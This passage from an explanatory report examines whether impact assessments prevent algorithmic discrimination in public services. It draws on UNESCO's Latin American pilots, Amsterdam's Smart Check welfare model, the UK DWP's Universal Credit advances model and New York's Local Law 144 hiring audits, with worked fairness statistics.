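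The number of pairs determines how small a gap the test can reliably detect. If the paired copies get different flags in 3% of 2,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points. That test would probably miss a gap of 0.61 points, which Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4o-mini. With 20,000 pairs, the margin falls to about 0.2 points. Extra pairs require only computing time and, unlike random investigations, don't disturb claimants.

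Even a large test covers only the prompt and format that the city used. If the bidder later asks the language model to rank ten claims instead of rating one, the order in which the claims are listed could affect the ranking, and the city has to test again.

### When the developer updates the model

Replacing the language model can invalidate the results even if the city and the bidder change nothing else. The gap that Gao and colleagues found in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo was reversed in GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap. A correction designed for GPT-3.5-turbo, such as a bonus for applicants with Black names, would have made GPT-4o-mini less fair.

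A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. The city therefore cannot assume that a name in last year's assessment refers to the same model today.

UNESCO asks teams how often they will retest a system in use and which components they will test. For the city, a yearly review would be too slow. Its contract specifies a fixed version of the language model and requires the bidder to announce any replacement three months ahead. Before the switch, the city reruns the whole test on the new version, using notes it has never given the bidder, so that nobody can tune the product to pass.

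Some changes come without notice, so each week the city also sends the same 500 old notes through the product. If the ratings shift by more than their usual variation, something in the software has changed and the city must run the full test. Developers eventually withdraw old versions, and the replacement may fail the test, so the bidder must also supply a fraud model that works without the ratings, even if it finds somewhat less fraud.

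## What assessments have found and changed in practice

The invented city has time, money and a supplier that answers its questions. Real organisations often have less time and money and less helpful suppliers, so their assessments are a better guide to what the method achieves. Four cases have a public record that covers, at least in part, what the assessors checked, what they found, what changed and who learned of it. Two concern models used to detect benefit fraud, one concerns hiring software, and one is UNESCO's own trial of its questionnaire.

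### UNESCO's pilots in Latin America

UNESCO tested its questionnaire with GobLab UAI, a public innovation lab at a Chilean university. The lab also worked with Chile's procurement agency for two years to develop good practice for buying AI. One of the two trial purchases in that project was a model for directing oversight and preventing fraud, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025).

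The fullest account of the UNESCO pilots is a case study on Apolitical, a website where public servants share their experience. Its author used AI assistance and drew mainly on what the participants and UNESCO reported. The pilots, launched in 2024, covered three countries:

- In Colombia, the Bogotá mayor's office assessed Chatico, the city's chatbot for citizen services.
- In Peru, the government's digital secretariat brought together five public bodies, with systems in agriculture, energy regulation, environmental certification and education.
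- In Paraguay, a private firm, Excelsis, assessed a chatbot that it uses for company data.

A team normally worked through the questionnaire together in one or two sessions of about half a day each. In Bogotá, this raised questions about how the city managed citizens' data and whether its governance of the chatbot was sufficient. In Paraguay, it exposed gaps between the questionnaire and national regulation. The Peruvian bodies learned mostly about the tool itself, which had to suit systems for purposes as different as farm support and energy regulation. Participants said they had looked closely at aspects of their systems for the first time and had started overdue conversations about responsible AI, and several called the experience transformative.

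They also asked for plainer language, an interactive online version, more environmental and social indicators, and a modular structure so that each institution could focus on the parts relevant to it. UNESCO says it is already revising the tool in response.

That revision is the only change on record. Apolitical notes that the published accounts do not detail what the institutions did afterwards, and it mentions no test of training data or comparison of results between groups. Two half-day sessions are enough to find that nobody is responsible for a chatbot's data, but far too short to audit labels or compare error rates. The sessions brought together staff who shared responsibility for a system, and the case study mentions no citizens taking part. The pilots are good evidence that institutions with very different levels of expertise can complete the questionnaire, but they provide hardly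 any evidence about whether it prevents discrimination.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had made this choice by hand, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and find more faulty applications among them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people in debt collection. The technical analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The project's history comes from Lighthouse's joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

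The city took most of the usual precautions. It used a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual features. The 15 features included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not sex, nationality, age or postcode. The city also carried out data protection, human rights and AI impact assessments, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register.

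The training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. City staff admitted that the label left room for subjective interpretation.

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city measured its caseworkers in the same way, and found that they tended to err against women and Dutch nationals instead.

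The size of the disparity depended heavily on the measure. Lighthouse published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |

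The city chose the third measure, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that the main harm was needless investigation, which should fall evenly on the groups. The measure divides the wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people with faulty applications. The published rates imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data had done nothing wrong, compared with 40% of the others. Innocent non-Dutch applicants were therefore 70% more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch ones, although the gap on the city's measure was only 30%. Even if the city had equalised its chosen measure, innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged.

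To correct the disparity, the data scientists reweighted the training records. They gave faulty applications more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for correct applications. This weakened the link between nationality and the label. On the earlier applications, the reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western nationals. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

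The correction made some disparities worse, which the city did not notice. Lighthouse found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the reweighting made this worse. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

In mid-2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The disparities returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It sent more people to investigators instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved attention.

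Part of this failure probably came from setting the threshold for a flag too low, because faulty applications were much more common in the training data than among live ones. Lighthouse points out that the city could have raised it. The reversed disparity is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, a rate 22% higher for women would have a 95% interval running from 8% lower to 61% higher. The project manager concluded that the city could not say definitely that the model was not discriminating.

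The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the project in autumn 2021. After it commented, the city used fewer features and dropped age. In March 2022 the Participation Council still asked the city to stop, because the experiment affected fundamental rights and only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, and the city continued. It informed the elected city council only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

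Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023, although project staff had wanted roughly another year to improve the model. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers. The city had already found that their errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the process and has postponed it several times.

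### The UK's model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores these requests for fraud risk, and staff decide whether to pay the ones it refers to them. The department began using machine learning for this in 2021–22, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.

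For years the public knew little about how the model treated different groups. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* states that the department had no plans to publish details of the algorithms. In an annual report, the department said a fairness analysis had given no immediate cause for concern, but it did not publish the results, which Public Law Project complained about in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

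The Public Law Project, a legal charity, eventually obtained an 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department again concluded that there were no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the department also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, and that the department's analyses of several pilot models showed disparities too.

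Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning. In response, the department promised to publish its bias analysis, as Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports. This led to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025.

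It uses two ratios. One compares how often the model refers members of a group with how often it refers members of a comparison group. The other compares how often the two groups' referrals are "correct", meaning that a member of staff refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
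| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group may be unreliable, because these claimants made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more troubling. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of those referrals were correct, so the share of people it wrongly referred must be more than 2.8 times as high in the older group. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, but the share of people wrongly referred was roughly 2.3 times as high among non-UK nationals.

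The department treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. This rule is too generous, as the figures for couples show. Suppose the model refers 100 of 1,000 single claimants and half of those referrals are wrong, which makes 50 wrongful checks. The published ratios imply that it would refer 83 of 1,000 couples and that only 12% of those referrals would be correct, which makes 73 wrongful checks. The department counts this as a good result because both ratios are below 1, even though couples would face more wrongful checks. They would do so whenever more than about a fifth of the referrals of single claimants are correct, but the department did not publish that share.

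The definition of a correct referral is also a weakness, because the model looks better when staff wrongly refuse an honest person. As a sensible safeguard, the department gives staff a mix of high-risk and randomly chosen requests. Staff do not know which are which, or that a model sent them.

Age was the only protected characteristic that the department measured. It compares groups only if at least 70% of the people concerned have answered its voluntary equality questions, and too few of those whom the model rated as high risk had done so. The rule guards against misleading results, but it leaves claimants with no published finding on ethnic origin, sex or disability. (The department does not treat a reported illness as equivalent to disability, or nationality as a protected characteristic.)

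The department decided to keep using the model and retrain it. It argued that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection, that a human makes every decision and that the median delay for an approved request is one day. One day is a modest burden, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes everyone whose request staff refused. The financial argument is also hard to judge, because the department estimates fraud and error on advances at between zero and £60 million a year. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a critic who notes how much of the justification depends on the scale of fraud and the tool's effectiveness.

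### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) to regulate automated tools for hiring and promotion, and enforcement began in July 2023. It was one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of algorithms, as Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* points out. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines start at $500 for a first violation, as Narayanan notes.

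The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio compares selection rates for tools that select people, and the share of each group above the median score for tools that give scores. The median may have little to do with how an employer uses the tool. If a company interviews only the top 5%, two groups can have equal shares above the median and very unequal shares among the people invited. There is no failing ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 may publish it and keep using the tool.

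According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision, what access the auditor gets, or how to interpret the evidence.

Few employers published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 in the first six months and notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Other researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a company without an audit is breaking the law or has concluded that its software falls outside the law's definition.

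For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. There was no central register, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The contents of the audits were often poor. An auditor may use test data when there are too few real records, and one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

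Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the limit in the four-fifths rule. But 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants, and some audits lacked this information for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. For example, if an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8. If another 20 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40 of 120 to 60 of 120, and the ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

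By this method, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Under either assumption, many disparities could have gone undetected, yet one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. Another auditor marked tools as having "passed" even when it lacked demographic data on most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

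The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports.

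The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is weak evidence of compliance because applicants often do not know that software screened them. The comptroller made that point in an announcement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), and added that the department had trouble detecting violations when employers disclosed nothing. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city promised to adopt most of the recommendations. The law does not require employers to report whether an audit led them to change or drop a tool, so its effect on applicants is hard to establish.

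### Do assessments prevent discrimination?

The argument for assessments is that an organisation that looks for discrimination before launch can correct or abandon the system before it harms anyone. This works only if the assessors look for the right harm, have the data to find it, report it candidly and can stop the project. The four cases offer mixed evidence on all of these conditions.

Even careful people find it difficult to identify the right harm to look for. Amsterdam focused on nationality and made matters worse for parents. DWP checked whether referrals were correct but paid less attention to how many honest people in each group were referred. Local Law 144 covers race and sex but not age or disability, and Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes this narrow scope partly to industry lobbying.

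People who carry out privacy assessments describe a similar problem. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 professionals from 17 countries, who thought the process neglected the interests of the people whose data were at stake. The interviewees also rarely weighed conflicts between protection goals. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and referrals, and nearly three-quarters worked in Europe, so the results can't be used to estimate how common these problems are.

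Missing data directly limited two of the four cases. DWP could not test most protected characteristics, and New York's auditors often did not know applicants' race or sex. Amsterdam had data on nationality, but a test on old applications did not predict what happened with new ones. This is the strongest evidence in any of the cases for repeating an assessment after launch, because the city would have recorded the model as fair if it had stopped testing after the reweighting.

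Public bodies differed most in how candid they were. Amsterdam gave reporters its code and internal documents when they asked, while DWP published its results only after a legal charity and a parliamentary committee pressed for them. What each body expected the documents to show may partly explain the difference, since Amsterdam opened its files when it believed its model was fair, but it kept cooperating after the pilot failed. Governments also cannot report candidly on systems they do not know about. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, a practice that state auditors examined in 2026 (City & State, 2026).

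Only Amsterdam stopped its project. It had planned a limited pilot and set conditions for success, and the official who could end the project would have had to defend it in public. DWP's model was already part of a national service and saving money when the department published its findings, so retraining it was a much easier choice than withdrawing it. By contrast, nobody tested the Dutch student-grant algorithm for more than ten years.

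Amsterdam's decision may not have prevented discrimination. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that the city returned to a process that was also biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct. These objections are a good reason to assess the caseworkers too, but not to use a model that was no better than they were. The assessment kept a flawed system from spreading, but it did not help the people whom caseworkers wrongly investigate.

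The researcher Hilde Weerts makes a more general objection in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. She argues that people can only really determine discrimination once it has happened, and that preventing it means dealing with its deeper causes. Amsterdam's first test is a partial counterexample, because experts found a large disparity without any consequences for applicants. But the disparity in the pilot appeared only when the decisions were real.

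### When self-assessment becomes a formality

Critics argue that organisations learn to fill in the forms without changing their plans. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, said the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with a bad idea. He had warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as migrant women. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, worried that the many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified at all.

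The interviews by Wairimu and colleagues support part of this criticism. Many organisations improvised procedures to fit their own processes, and few closely followed an established method. Interviewees liked the idea of combining several assessments into one, but feared assessment fatigue. An improvised procedure may suit an organisation better than a published one, but it also makes it easier to leave out awkward questions, and fatigue gives teams a reason to do so.

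Defenders reply that assessments should be made harder to ignore, through publication, outside review, participation and legal consequences. Each of these measures has helped in at least one of the cases but has also failed.

Once DWP's ratios were published, outsiders could recalculate what they meant for older claimants. But a published document can also mislead. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check lists it as out of use, yet after an update in September 2025 the entry still claimed that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff. The pilot had cast serious doubt on the first claim and contradicted the second. *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini, 2026) proposes a disclosure template that explicitly includes discontinued systems, so that other governments can learn from failures. An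 organisation should therefore publish both the assessment and what happened after it, and keep the old versions.

Readers also need to be able to understand an assessment. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes a short, plain summary of an AI system's risks and benefits, which the researchers tested on 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Participants read either the card or a full report, then wrote an email for or against a proposed system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The researchers were testing their own design, and writing an email is a limited task, but the result held in all three groups. Anyone checking the calculations will still need the full report. The invented city publishes both, with the summary in its two main languages.

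The value of *outside review* depends on the reviewer's access and incentives. Deloitte approved Smart Check, and New York's auditors were formally independent of the employers. The most useful reviews came from people the organisation had not chosen. The state's auditors found at least 17 problems where the city had found one, and the reporters found the disadvantage to parents. Holstege and colleagues note that auditors often struggle to get data and that some never have to disclose their reports.

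European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving reporters its applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this was the first arrangement of its kind. The reporters had to trust the city, which could have invented the numbers and could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. An outside reviewer with supervised access to the records would be a stronger check.

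*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds governance and risk assessment to the comparison of selection rates that New York requires. This wider scope might catch an employer that never looks at its audit results, but it also leaves more to the auditor's judgement.

*Participation* changed details in Amsterdam but not the decision. The Participation Council persuaded the city to remove features, but its main objection had no formal effect. The project manager thought the group was too emotional about the benefit system ever to approve the model. That may be true, but the council's concern about discrimination proved justified, while the three expert bodies had all approved the model. When the people consulted cannot reject a proposal, they will tend to influence only its details.

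Giving every consulted group a veto would go too far, because a small committee may not speak for all 35,000 of Amsterdam's welfare recipients. A reasonable compromise is to make officials answer an objection in front of elected representatives before a pilot starts. The invented city therefore agrees that if the claimants' advice service opposes the purchase, the council will debate and vote on it before the head of benefits signs the contract.

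Legal consequences work only if someone enforces them. In Canada, the duties attached to a system depend on its questionnaire score. New York's law sets no limit on the disparity a hiring tool may show, and the city barely checked whether employers complied. A fine of $500 is also small compared with what a large employer might save by automating its hiring. However, a strict limit would give companies more reason to search for data on which their tools pass, and New York's rules on test data and pooled records already make this fairly easy.

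A public buyer can write consequences into a contract without waiting for legislation. The city's contract limits false positive rates and specifies that the random checks will be used to test compliance. If the model exceeds the limit by more than chance can explain, the provider has three months to correct it. If it fails to, the city may end the contract without paying for the remaining years.
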